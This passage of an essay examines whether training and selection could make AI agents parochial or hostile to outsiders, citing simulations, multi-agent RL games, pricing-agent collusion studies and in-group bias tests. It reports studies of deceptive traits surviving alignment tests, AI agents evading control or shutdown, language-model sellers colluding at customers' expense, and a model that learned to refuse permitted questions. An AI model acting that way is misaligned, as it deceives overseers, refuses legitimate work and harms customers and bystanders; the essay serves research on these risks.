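Biologists call it spite when an individual harms itself in order to harm another. A tagged agent loses 50 times as many points as the agent that tags it. If survival depended on an agent's score relative to the population average, tagging would help the tagger only when that ratio exceeded the number of other agents. In a population of 50 there are 49 others, so a reward network that made its agent tag purely out of spite could barely have persisted. The same tag would put the tagger at a disadvantage among a thousand agents and give it a large advantage among three. The other agents that aren't tagged also benefit, and they lose no points.

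In Harvest, players with individual reward networks tagged each other more than players who shared a network based on recent earnings. They may have done so out of spite, or to punish greedy pickers.

### Selection among released models

After a company releases a model, other people help decide whether it stays in use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent on a single agent to the development of one organism, and natural selection to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, who determine which models people use, copy or ban. The analogy is loose, because the paper also calls gradient descent a selection pressure, currently the most prominent one. But it helps distinguish how a model acquires a disposition from whether models with that disposition stay in use.

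*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* considers it plausible that evolution favoured vengefulness, aggression and spite towards out-groups in humans. It suggests that competitive training could favour such traits in AI systems if developers select systems by their performance relative to other agents, or if the agents' objectives conflict, as when several need control of the same limited resource. In both cases, one agent gains when another loses. The paper describes it as still largely an open question whether agents rewarded in this way are more prone to conflict.

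Selection among language models also starts from the dispositions they already have. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language models played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in every generation. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that the same selection rule can have different results with different models.

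### Selection by alignment tests

A company that builds each model from its best predecessors needs a way to identify them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens if the company relies on alignment tests, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as people want.

Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. Its alignment signal is its contribution to the test score, and its true value is its effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive but its value is negative. Models with higher test scores have more descendants, with probabilities given by the softmax function. True value does not directly affect which models reproduce. A child inherits all its parent's beliefs, though in some versions a mutation can replace a belief with a random one.

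The outcome depends mainly on $\rho$, the correlation between signal and value. Before any selection takes place, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

The share of deceptive beliefs, which score well on the test but are harmful, is 25% if test scores are uncorrelated with true value, and still about 10% at a correlation of 0.8. In the simplest simulations, selection with an uncorrelated test raised the share from 25% to 35%, because it removed beliefs that scored badly and kept those that scored well, whether or not they were harmful. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained.

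Mutation gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection in these runs, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But the models' true value did not improve with their test scores. With mutation, average true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

Eicher also tried to improve the tests. When evaluators gradually became better at recognizing true value, deceptive beliefs became less common, but test scores also fell. Average true value fell when the only change was replacing old questions with new ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs. Combining both measures with mutation raised true value and reduced deception without lowering test scores.

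The simulation has no groups or outsiders, so it can't show whether selection favours hostility. But a test could easily miss harm to outsiders, especially if it only measures how well a model serves its user. Selecting models by their scores on such a test wouldn't directly favour or discourage the harm, though a habit of harming outsiders could still spread if the models that had it happened to score well.

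### When learning outpaces selection

Selection matters less when models can improve by learning and pass on what they learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by the economists Lo and Zhao (2026), compares three ways a population can adapt to a change in its environment.

In each generation of the model, every individual chooses between two actions. The environment determines which one succeeds, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds in 60% of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all chose the first action would do well until that action first failed, and then die out.

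Lo and Zhao raise the first action's chance of success from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new environment. They measure how long the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it loses by being badly adapted.

| Mechanism | How behaviour changes | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only through the spread of the lineage that is already adapted | 145 |
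| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation, and offspring inherit the improvement | 22 |
| Agent-directed | An agent also tries out a variant of itself before learning | 6.2 |

With five variants to choose from in each generation, the last figure falls to 4.1. The order is partly built into the model, because learners always move in the right direction and the agent-directed mechanism adds a further improvement to the same learning. Lamarckian adaptation is faster in the long run only if learning closes enough of the gap per generation, which in this example means more than 7.8%.

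As the learners catch up, the lineages become more alike, so selection has fewer differences to act on. AI development resembles the Lamarckian case when developers build a new model from an old one and keep what it has learned. In that case, how models treat outsiders will depend more on what training rewards than on which companies' models survive.

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents approach that target as quickly as they would the right one, and they reach it sooner if they try more variants. Selection can eventually correct the error across the population because it depends on real success, but this takes very long if the error is small. Selection would not correct an error that harmed only outsiders and had no effect on reproduction.

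Occasional punishment may not be enough to make a whole lineage behave well either. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an environment that rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. A lineage whose copies always put the task first dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. A lineage can survive by dividing its copies between the two behaviors, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions an 80–20 split grows fastest. If the rule forbade harming bystanders, four-fifths of the copies would still break it whenever it got in the way of the task. In practice, companies can retrain a model that misbehaves, so a lineage need not die out after one failure.

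### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known evolutionary argument about AI, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), makes the much broader claim that competition will tend to make the most influential AI agents selfish, even if many developers try to prevent it.

He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in how far variants spread. AI agents meet all three, because they vary, developers build new agents from old ones, and some gain more users than others.

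Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries limits how much any one developer's good intentions matter. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will generally do better. Developers who insist on the stricter rule will fall behind those who don't. People will also hand over more and more decisions to AI agents because it is cheaper, and may eventually let the agents design their own successors.

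Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps an agent spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has selfish intentions. Useful agents will spread, but agents that acquire influence, are hard to switch off or only appear useful may spread too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even counts it as selfish for an AI to help people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

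Hendrycks then considers whether the mechanisms that made animals cooperative could also protect humans from AI. He expects reciprocity to last only as long as humans have something to offer. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour other AIs, which resemble one another far more than they resemble us. He writes that group selection "promotes in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness", as in chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack other troops. He expects AIs to regard each other as their group and to compete with humans.

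### How far the argument reaches

Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet that they predict very little. They don't specify how strong selection is or which traits it rewards. Hendrycks applies them to web browsers. Google Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out because users found Chrome faster and more reliable, so selection favoured a better product.

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also covers much more than hostility. He says that an AI that puts someone out of work by taking over a task is often behaving selfishly, although it isn't hostile to that person. Most of his argument requires only that agents give no weight to human losses (*b* = 0). Such indifference could be catastrophic if the agents are powerful, but it isn't parochial altruism.

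Only Hendrycks's remarks on kin and group selection predict something like parochial altruism, and they are the weakest part of his argument. Kin selection spreads a gene for helping relatives because the relatives then have more offspring. (Hendrycks reverses the condition for this, which is that relatedness must be greater than the ratio of cost to benefit.) Copies of a model are as closely related as possible, but helping one another does not by itself produce more of them.

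Group selection makes groups vicious only if they can gain from attacking one another, and not always then. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, it made players cooperate with their own group but gave them no reason to harm other groups, because groups never met. Choi and Bowles's simulated foragers did meet other groups, but still spent long periods mostly at peace.

Hendrycks has a good answer to the further objection that people decide which models to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to breed. He argues that competition limits people's choices, since a company that rejects a profitable but unscrupulous agent may lose its customers to a competitor that uses it. His case for the longer term is more speculative, because it assumes that humans will stop making these decisions.

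*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when selection would favour AI systems that help humans. In the model, some AI copies spend resources on serving humans, while others use everything for their own replication. If the help simply makes humanity richer, all AI lineages benefit equally, but those that helped have fewer resources left for replication, so helping puts them at a disadvantage.

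Copies of a model share parameters and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many of them at once. If humans then restore mainly the copies that have helped them, selection can favour helping even though it slows replication in normal times.

This requires humans to recognize fairly accurately which AI systems have helped, and the systems to keep depending on humans for repairs. Either condition could fail. People may not make the effort to recognize helpful systems, since much of the benefit goes to others who make no effort, and AI systems may learn to repair themselves. Harsh penalties don't solve the problem if evaluation is imperfect, because they can make evading control more rewarding than complying.

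Lo and Zhao therefore partly agree with Hendrycks about the long run, but they make his conclusion depend on conditions that people can influence. Their results come from a mathematical model, not observations of AI systems. They assume that copies which serve only themselves harm humans, so the model doesn't explain how hostility could arise.

### Usefulness to buyers and hostility to outsiders

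A model usually spreads because people pay to use it. They want good work at a low price, and care about harm to others only if they hear about it and either object to it or have to pay for it, for instance through lawsuits. Selection by buyers therefore favours a positive weight on the buyer's payoff but need not favour any particular weight on outsiders, so the most likely result is indifference to outsiders. Harmful habits may also spread because they accompany good results, as in Eicher's simulation. Lo and Zhao's insurance mechanism does not protect outsiders who have no influence over which systems get repaired.

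Hostility in an agent is useful to buyers who profit from other people's losses. An army will pay for an agent that makes its opponents lose equipment, and a company may pay for one that makes a competitor lose a contract. But a model sold to many buyers will work for both sides of some conflicts, so it would have to oppose whoever the current client's rival is. A lasting hostility towards one group is more likely if the developer sells to only one side and trains each new model on records of its predecessor's victories.

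For a model's copies to become hostile to other models, they would also have to meet those models in a setting where one agent can affect another's success, such as a market in which they negotiate or a project in which one reviews another's code. Benchmarks usually test models separately, so a model cannot improve its rank by damaging a rival.

Selection also favors spite more readily when there are fewer competitors. By the same calculation as for tagging, spite is favored in a market of three models if it harms a rival more than twice as much as it harms the attacker. In a market of fifty, it would have to harm the rival more than 49 times as much. In either market, buyers must also overlook or tolerate the damage.

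A model with many users would often encounter its own copies, so it would need a marker, such as writing style, to recognize them and avoid harming them. The next version would also have to inherit the habit.

A company could create most of these conditions by accident. Suppose it has two main competitors, and customers let its agents review work by the competitors' agents. Versions that are slightly too harsh on that work bring in more business, and the company trains the next version on records from the most profitable one. Selection then rewards the model for its rivals' losses, even though no one asked for hostility and customers may see only that the reviewer is strict.

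## Rewards that count, ignore or reverse the interests of outsiders

Gradient descent optimizes the training objective regardless of what customers and competing companies select for, and in most training runs a developer writes that objective. How an agent learns to treat outsiders should therefore depend first on whether the objective includes their interests.

### The same act under different objectives

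The objective of an agent that works in a team can have three parts:

$$\text{objective} = \text{own reward} + w \times \text{team's reward} + \lambda \times \text{outsiders' reward}$$

The weights $w$ and $\lambda$ are part of the objective, while *a* and *b* describe how an agent behaves. If training works as intended, *a* comes to match $w$ and *b* to match $\lambda$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act gains the team, including the agent, 3 points but also loses it 1, and that an outsider loses 5. The act changes the objective by $2 - 5\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to the outsider's loss, so training favours the act if $\lambda$ is below 0.4. A developer who counts outsiders' losses at a third of their value would therefore still train the agent to commit the act.

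A reward can also depend on beating a rival. The rival's loss then counts as a gain with some weight $\kappa$, which is the same as setting $\lambda$ to $-\kappa$. The act now adds $2 + 5\kappa$, so training always favours it. Training can even favour an act that harms the team. If an act loses the team 1 and the rival 5, it adds $5\kappa - 1$, which is positive once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.2.

| Weight on the outsider ($\lambda$) | Change in the objective if the harm gains the team 2 | Change if the harm costs the team 1 |
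|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

A weight of zero on outsiders' interests produces indifference, so the agent harms outsiders only when doing so is useful to it. An agent learns hostility if the objective rewards outsiders' losses enough to make up for what the agent loses by causing them. A weight of −0.1 would not make the agent hostile in this example, but it would if the agent had a weapon that did more damage or reduced its own reward less.

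Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a similar scale. Each agent receives its own reward plus $\lambda$ times the average reward of the others. When $\lambda$ is 1, the agent values others' welfare as much as its own. At 0 it ignores them, and at −1 it values harming them as much as helping itself. If every agent is at −1, their combined rewards always add up to zero, so one agent can gain only if another loses.

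### Rivals whose losses count as gains

A developer can create a negative weight without intending hostility, by scoring agents against one another. If each of $N$ agents is scored on its lead over the average of the others, $\kappa$ is $1/(N-1)$. The harmful act that loses an agent 1 point and does 5 points of damage then raises its score if there are at most five agents. The arithmetic is the same as for spite in population-based training, but here the gradient favors spite directly, without a step that discards low-scoring agents.

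Relative scoring matters only if agents can affect one another's results. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses the standard result that subtracting a quantity from the return leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average if the agent's action has no influence on that quantity. If a developer grades copies of a model against one another, the comparison gives the copies a reason to sabotage each other when they share a workspace, but not when they work on separate maths problems.

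Two experiments with versions of Harvest, one of the games that Wang and colleagues used, illustrate the difference. A tag again took 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target, so tagging is rewarding in itself once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.02. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained some populations in which each agent was rewarded only for its own points. These agents tagged each other so often at first that their scores were negative, but they quickly learned to stop. An objective that ignored the other players was therefore enough to remove harm that also lowered the agents' own scores, but it did not make them cooperative, and they went on to overharvest the apples.

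Mohamed and colleagues gave some of their agents an aversion to inequality, penalizing them both for being behind the others and for being ahead. The penalty for being behind gives an agent a reason to tag whoever leads. Agents that could see the others' true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or tagged one another, and the group's average total was −1,935 points. The penalty for being ahead probably explains part of the lost harvest, so the result does not isolate the effect of relative payoffs, but it does show that a term meant to make agents fairer can put a negative weight on the rewards of some of them.

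### Pricing algorithms and their customers

The best-studied case of learners harming people whose interests their objective leaves out comes from economics. Companies increasingly let software set their prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether such software could learn to keep prices high without being told to.

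The simulated market had two sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. In each period, the algorithms set prices simultaneously, customers bought less of a product if its price had risen, and each algorithm received its own firm's profit as its reward. Each unit cost 1 to supply. If each firm maximized its own profit for a single period, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The algorithms could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.93.

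The algorithms used Q-learning, in which a table stores an estimate of future profit for every price in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. There were therefore 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After charging price $p$ in situation $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, an algorithm updated the corresponding entry to

$$(1 - l)\,Q(s,p) + l\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big]$$

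Here $l$ is the learning rate, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\delta = 0.95$ is the weight of the next period's profit relative to the current period's. The algorithms first chose prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. This method is reinforcement learning but not gradient descent, and each update changes only one entry in the table.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as the share of the possible extra profit that the firms obtained:

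$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, with 1,000 runs each, $\Delta$ ranged from 70% to 90%. In the most closely studied combination, $\Delta$ averaged 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. Its rival then cut its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, but by then the algorithm that cut first had lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profits. More than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. Algorithms that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, priced almost competitively.

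When an agent's reward gives outsiders no weight, its treatment of them depends on how they can affect that reward. Each algorithm's reward left out both the rival's profit and the customers' welfare. The rival could retaliate, so each algorithm learned to leave it a good share of the profit. Customers could only buy less, which made prices above the monopoly level unprofitable but did not protect them from prices just below it.

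Self-interest is enough to explain this cooperation between AI systems at the expense of humans, although the two algorithms can look like an in-group exploiting outsiders. Neither was rewarded for the other's gains, and neither gave up profit to make customers worse off.

The experiment's main weakness as a model of real markets is slow learning. At typical settings, learning took about 850,000 periods, and a firm could hardly let an algorithm experiment for that long.

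### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need such long practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 periods. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and left notes for themselves between periods. Both versions of the prompt asked for maximum long-run profit. The first stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, while the second encouraged experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, but much further under the first.

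The agents' notes often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues restarted finished simulations from an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war and let the agent set its price again. The agent chose a higher price.

Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the first prompt, average prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs but the monopoly level in only about 5%. Under the second prompt, they exceeded the competitive level in 29% of runs.

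*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) examines what happens when sellers run on different models. Each market had four firms and lasted 200 periods, with 20 runs for each combination of models. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers and turned reasoning off or down to the minimum. The prompt told each agent to maximize its firm's cumulative profit and did not mention competitors' strategies or coordination.

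| Model behind all four firms | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT agents did not compete, and their prices drifted above the monopoly level without settling. The firms therefore earned less, and customers paid more, than at the monopoly price. Agents hostile to customers might accept lower profits to harm them, but these agents were much more likely just bad at setting prices.

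On Lee's figures, moving all four firms from the competitive price of 1.33 to the monopoly price of 2.05 raises their combined profit by 0.48 per period. Customers lose about 0.66, calculated with the standard formula for this type of demand. A joint objective would therefore favour the monopoly price over the competitive one unless it gave customers' losses more than about 0.7 times the weight it gave firms' gains.

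Markets with a mixture of models were not, on the whole, significantly less collusive than those with one model. Only the market with one firm per model fell below the average for single-model markets. The agents received the prices of firms A to D but no information about which models their competitors used, so high prices among copies are not evidence that models favor copies of themselves. The model that pushed prices up tended to earn less than the models that followed with slightly lower prices.

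Unlike Calvano and colleagues' algorithms, these models did not update their parameters in response to profits. Their goal came from the prompt, and their knowledge of price wars presumably came from their training data. These experiments therefore show what happens when someone tells a trained model to pursue profit, not how training on profit would change it.

Economists disagree about whether all such results should be called collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by a threat of punishment. Lee cites studies in which high prices arose because algorithms had explored too little, and *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) traces high prices to sellers that learn from a wrong model of the market. The distinction matters to courts because antitrust law generally requires an agreement, but customers pay the higher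 price either way.

Real markets also provide some evidence. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), Affonso found that when customers delegate their shopping to AI agents, platforms and sellers can each learn to exploit the agents' biases in ways that complement each other, again without an agreement.

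### Rewards for teams and relatives

Researchers who want learners to cooperate often write concern for others into the reward, instead of letting it evolve as Wang and colleagues did. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divide each agent's reward among three levels:

$$R = \psi \times \text{own reward} + \phi \times \text{team average} + \omega \times \text{system average}$$

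The three weights add up to 1, and the system consists of all agents in the game. An agent with $\phi = 1$ is rewarded only for its team's results, so other teams' results have zero weight.

In their first experiment, 25 agents in five teams played a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5, and agents could see which team a partner belonged to. When the reward was entirely individual, all the agents learned to defect. When the reward was entirely the team's, almost all of them learned to cooperate with outsiders as well as teammates. They should have helped only teammates, because helping an outsider still lowered the team's total payoff by 1.

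Radke and colleagues suspect that rewards from teammates gave a strong signal in favour of cooperating and that sharing rewards made learning less noisy. The agents were neural networks that used the same parameters for every partner, so a habit learned with teammates may have carried over to others. This did not always happen, and agents with a pure team reward learned to cooperate in five of the nine combinations of costs and meeting rates.

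The second experiment used Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if agents clean a reservoir. Six agents formed three teams of two. When all six shared every reward equally, four cleaned and only two picked apples. Giving 20% of the weight to each agent's own apples led to a better division of two cleaners and four pickers, and raised the average reward by 33%. Agents that put 80% of the weight on their team and 20% on themselves did almost as well, even though they gave no weight to other teams' rewards. All the teams used the same reservoir, so a team that cleaned for its own benefit also helped the others.

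A team reward can thus benefit outsiders when their interests happen to match the team's, but in the pricing experiments they did not.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, replace teams with degrees of kinship. Each agent carries a string of artificial genes, and $h_{ij}$ is the share of positions at which agents $i$ and $j$ have the same gene. An agent's reward is the sum of everyone's payoffs, weighted by similarity:

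$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \ne i} h_{ij}\, r_j$$

If helping lowers an agent's own payoff by $c$ and raises the other agent's by $b$, it increases the helper's reward when $h_{ij}\,b > c$. This is Hamilton's rule, the condition for kin selection to favor helping. Rosseau and colleagues trained 64 Q-learning agents, one for each possible string of six genes that each had two variants. The agents could recognize individual opponents but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents that were genetically similar enough, and the similarity required rose with $c$, as the rule predicts.

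So the reward produced favouritism towards relatives without any reproduction or selection. It did not produce hostility, because similarity runs from 0 to 1 and the weight on another agent is therefore never negative. An agent is indifferent to those that share none of its genes.

Rosseau and colleagues expect adversaries to appear when resources become scarce. In their example, type A shares 60% of its genes with each of B and C, while B and C share only 20% with each other. B and C might then fight, while A remains on good terms with both and might mediate between them. They have not yet tested this.

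The formula can reward an agent for attacking another. Suppose one agent can take a unit of food from another by using up half a unit in the fight. It gains 0.5 and weights the other's loss by $h$, the fraction of genes they share, so attacking raises its reward if $h$ is less than one half. B and C would attack each other, but neither would attack A. They would be fighting over food, so they would have no reason to attack if there were enough for everyone. If a developer applied such a reward to language models and used similar parameters as a sign of kinship, the reward would also give no weight to people's interests.

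### What designers leave out or measure badly

These experiments support a hopeful reply to the inference from human parochialism to AI parochialism. Unlike evolution, AI training has a designer, who can give outsiders a positive weight in the reward if they don't want agents to harm them. None of the team and kinship rewards above contained a negative weight. McKee and colleagues' reward formula also allows competitive preferences, but they used only settings from selfish to altruistic.

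The first limit on this control is that it covers only the parties the designer includes. In Radke and colleagues' reward, "system" means the agents in the game, so a person living downstream of the reservoir would have no weight even at $\omega = 1$. A designer may also leave out a party the agents were never supposed to reach, such as Hugging Face in July 2026. Anyone the objective does not mention has zero weight, even if nobody decided that they don't matter.

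Legal damages can add some of the missing weight on customers' losses. If a court awards customers $m$ times their loss with probability $q$, a firm should expect to pay $qm$ times the loss, so $\lambda$ is effectively $qm$. With triple damages and a one-in-ten chance of detection, $\lambda$ would be 0.3. This would reduce the incentive to overcharge, but on Lee's figures the four firms together would still prefer the monopoly price to the competitive one.

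Garra tested a remedy of this kind on language-model sellers. Charging them expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level. A warning in the prompt lowered prices less, and adding a third seller that set random prices lowered them most. Lee cites a similar finding by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. However, damages help only those who can find out that they have been harmed and sue.

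A designer who includes everyone's interests in an agent's reward still has to measure how each of them is doing. Mohamed and colleagues studied agents that could not see one another's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward and then estimated what it would have earned in another agent's place. These estimates were good enough for agents to learn to cooperate in three games. In the game Cleanup, agents averse to inequality did better with estimates than with true rewards, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards were misleading because an agent that had just eaten looked far better off than one that was cleaning, although apples would soon grow for the cleaner. The agents using estimates also took expected future rewards into account.

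A proxy can work without being exact, but it can fail when circumstances change. When agents could see only part of the map, the same forward-looking estimate made inequality-averse agents react to inequalities that did not exist, and their cooperation collapsed. The method also assumes that the same events are good for everyone. An agent rewarded for closing support requests could not learn from its own reward how a wrong answer harms the customer.

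Giving positive weight to the group's total does not protect every individual either. In Cleanup, the group that collected the most apples, about 1,530 per game, had agents that valued the others' average success. Its poorest member got nothing, and its two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning.

Designers can instead infer what people want from what they do, but Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that the same behaviour can come from a wish to help or a wish to hurt. Someone who blocks a colleague may want to stand in that spot or may dislike the colleague. When Villin and Dimitrakakis used methods that confused people's own goals with their attitudes to others, agents meant to be altruistic could act as adversaries. Watching the same individuals in different groups largely solved the problem, because their own goals stay the same when their partners change.

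### Contests and unintended lessons

Developers sometimes choose a negative weight. Training a program against an opponent whose loss is its gain has produced superhuman players of Go and chess, because the opponent improves along with the learner. A Go program can only place stones, so it cannot harm anyone outside the game. But a language model trained to win negotiations does so by writing messages, as it will later do with customers and colleagues. Developers can also train it on cooperative tasks, and it may learn to distinguish contests from other conversations. No experiment described here tests whether rewards for beating opponents make a model more hostile elsewhere.

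Finally, agents do not always learn what the objective rewards. The agents in Radke and colleagues' teams treated outsiders better than their reward required. The GPT sellers set prices that hurt their own profits. In Calvano and colleagues' study, which used much simpler algorithms, both sellers learned the best response to each other in only about half of the runs, though they came close in the rest. What agents learn unintentionally can also be harmful. When Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers to one kind of question, it ended up refusing the other kind.

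More training usually brings an agent closer to its objective, but only in situations that the training includes. If an agent never meets an outsider during training, a positive $\lambda$ has no effect, and its conduct toward outsiders will depend on habits it acquired for other reasons. Developers therefore cannot infer *b* from the objective. They can estimate it by offering the trained agent choices like those in the example above, including some in which harming an outsider is useful and some in which it only hurts the team.

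## Group bias in models trained on human text

A language model picks up habits in pretraining, before any developer rewards it. The pretraining text includes war speeches, match reports, party manifestos and family quarrels, and many of the people who wrote these took a side. A model could therefore become parochial even if no groups competed during its training and its rewards had nothing to do with groups.

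### How prediction passes on a bias

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that a share $p$ of the sentences beginning with "They are" go on to say something negative, and that the model expects this with probability $q$. If we lump all other continuations together, the average loss is

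$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest when $q$, the share of sentences the model predicts will be negative, equals $p$, the share that are. If 30% of the sentences beginning with "They are" are negative, a model that predicts 20% has an average loss of 0.639, and one that predicts 30% has a loss of 0.611, so gradient descent moves $q$ towards 30%. If only 15% of the sentences beginning with "We are" are negative, the model learns that too, and it then writes negative sentences about "them" more often than about "us".

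In the evolutionary models, favouritism spread because it helped the agents who practised it. In pretraining, favouritism only has to be common in the text for a model to learn it, because the loss does not depend on whether the writers gained anything from their bias.

The model also learns a more flexible bias than a person's loyalty. Someone who grows up in one town learns to side with it, but the model is trained to predict newspapers from both that town and its rival. The best way to predict both is to learn that writers speak well of their own group, and to infer from the context which group that is. If models become parochial in this way, the group they favor should change when the prompt implies a different "we".

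A model can also predict what a partisan would write without acting like one. Post-training teaches it to answer as an assistant, and the assistant need not share the prejudices of every writer the model can imitate.

### Sentences about "us" and "them"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models by having them complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". They collected 2,000 sentences per model, and a separate program classified each as positive, neutral or negative. They defined in-group solidarity as "we" sentences being more often positive than "they" sentences, and out-group hostility as "they" sentences being more often negative.

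In 56 of the tests, the model simply continued the two words. All but four models showed solidarity with "we", and all but six showed hostility toward "they". Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they" than for "we". A 115% increase in the odds raises a 20% chance of a negative sentence to 35%.

Hu and colleagues took human sentences from four large collections of web text commonly used for pretraining. "We" sentences had 68% higher odds of being positive than "they" sentences, and "they" sentences had 70% higher odds of being negative than "we" sentences. Most of the models did not differ significantly from the human average, as one would expect if they had learned the bias from such text.

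"Hostility" is a strong word for this measure. People often write "they are" about someone who has done something wrong, and writing a rude sentence requires no sacrifice. The results show that models write differently about insiders and outsiders, but provide little evidence about whether a model would harm an outsider, let alone give something up to do so.

A second experiment gives better evidence about the source of the bias. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three families of older models on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Before fine-tuning, "we" sentences had 86% higher odds of being positive than "they" sentences, and "they" sentences had 83% higher odds of being negative than "we" sentences. Afterwards, these figures were 361% and 550%. GPT-2, a small model, reproduced the partisan bias of its training text, writing "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America"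 after training on Republican posts and "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on filtered versions of the posts. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences, half of the negative "they" sentences or half of both made little difference to the model's bias. Removing all of both kinds left GPT-2 about as biased as before fine-tuning, or less so. The training method was the same each time and no groups competed, so the difference must come from the text. However, the experiment used one very small model and changed only its fine-tuning data. Nobody knows whether filtering the much larger pretraining text of a current model would work as well.

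### What post-training changes

Models trained to follow instructions were less biased on the whole, but Hu and colleagues had to test many of them with a different, longer prompt, which asked for help finishing a sentence and supplied some surrounding text. The prompt itself can change the result. Among the few models that could answer both prompts, the longer one lowered both measures of bias in one model and raised both in another.

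Comparisons within a model family are more informative. Instruction-tuned models showed less hostility than their base models, which had only been pretrained, but no less solidarity. Models that were also trained on people's preferences between answers tended to show less of both. However, these models received a longer prompt, so this second comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

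The bias persisted in ordinary use after post-training. Hu and colleagues also analysed two large collections of real chatbot conversations. According to Tech Policy Press' *new research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, the models' "we" sentences were 80% more likely to be positive and their "they" sentences 57% more likely to be negative. For users, the figures were 86% and 158%. Some of the models' sentences were presumably in texts that users had requested, such as campaign speeches, so the models may have been reflecting their users as well as their training.

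An older study, *I Am Not Them* (2024), also suggests that models adopt whatever side the prompt gives them. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues told three chatbots to answer a questionnaire as someone who valued either individualism or collectivism. The chatbots agreed slightly more with statements of their assigned values, and their agreement with statements of the opposite values fell by three times as much on average. But the prompt described a person who gave "extremely more importance" to one of the two, so the chatbots were partly following instructions when they rejected the other.

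### Dividing points between groups

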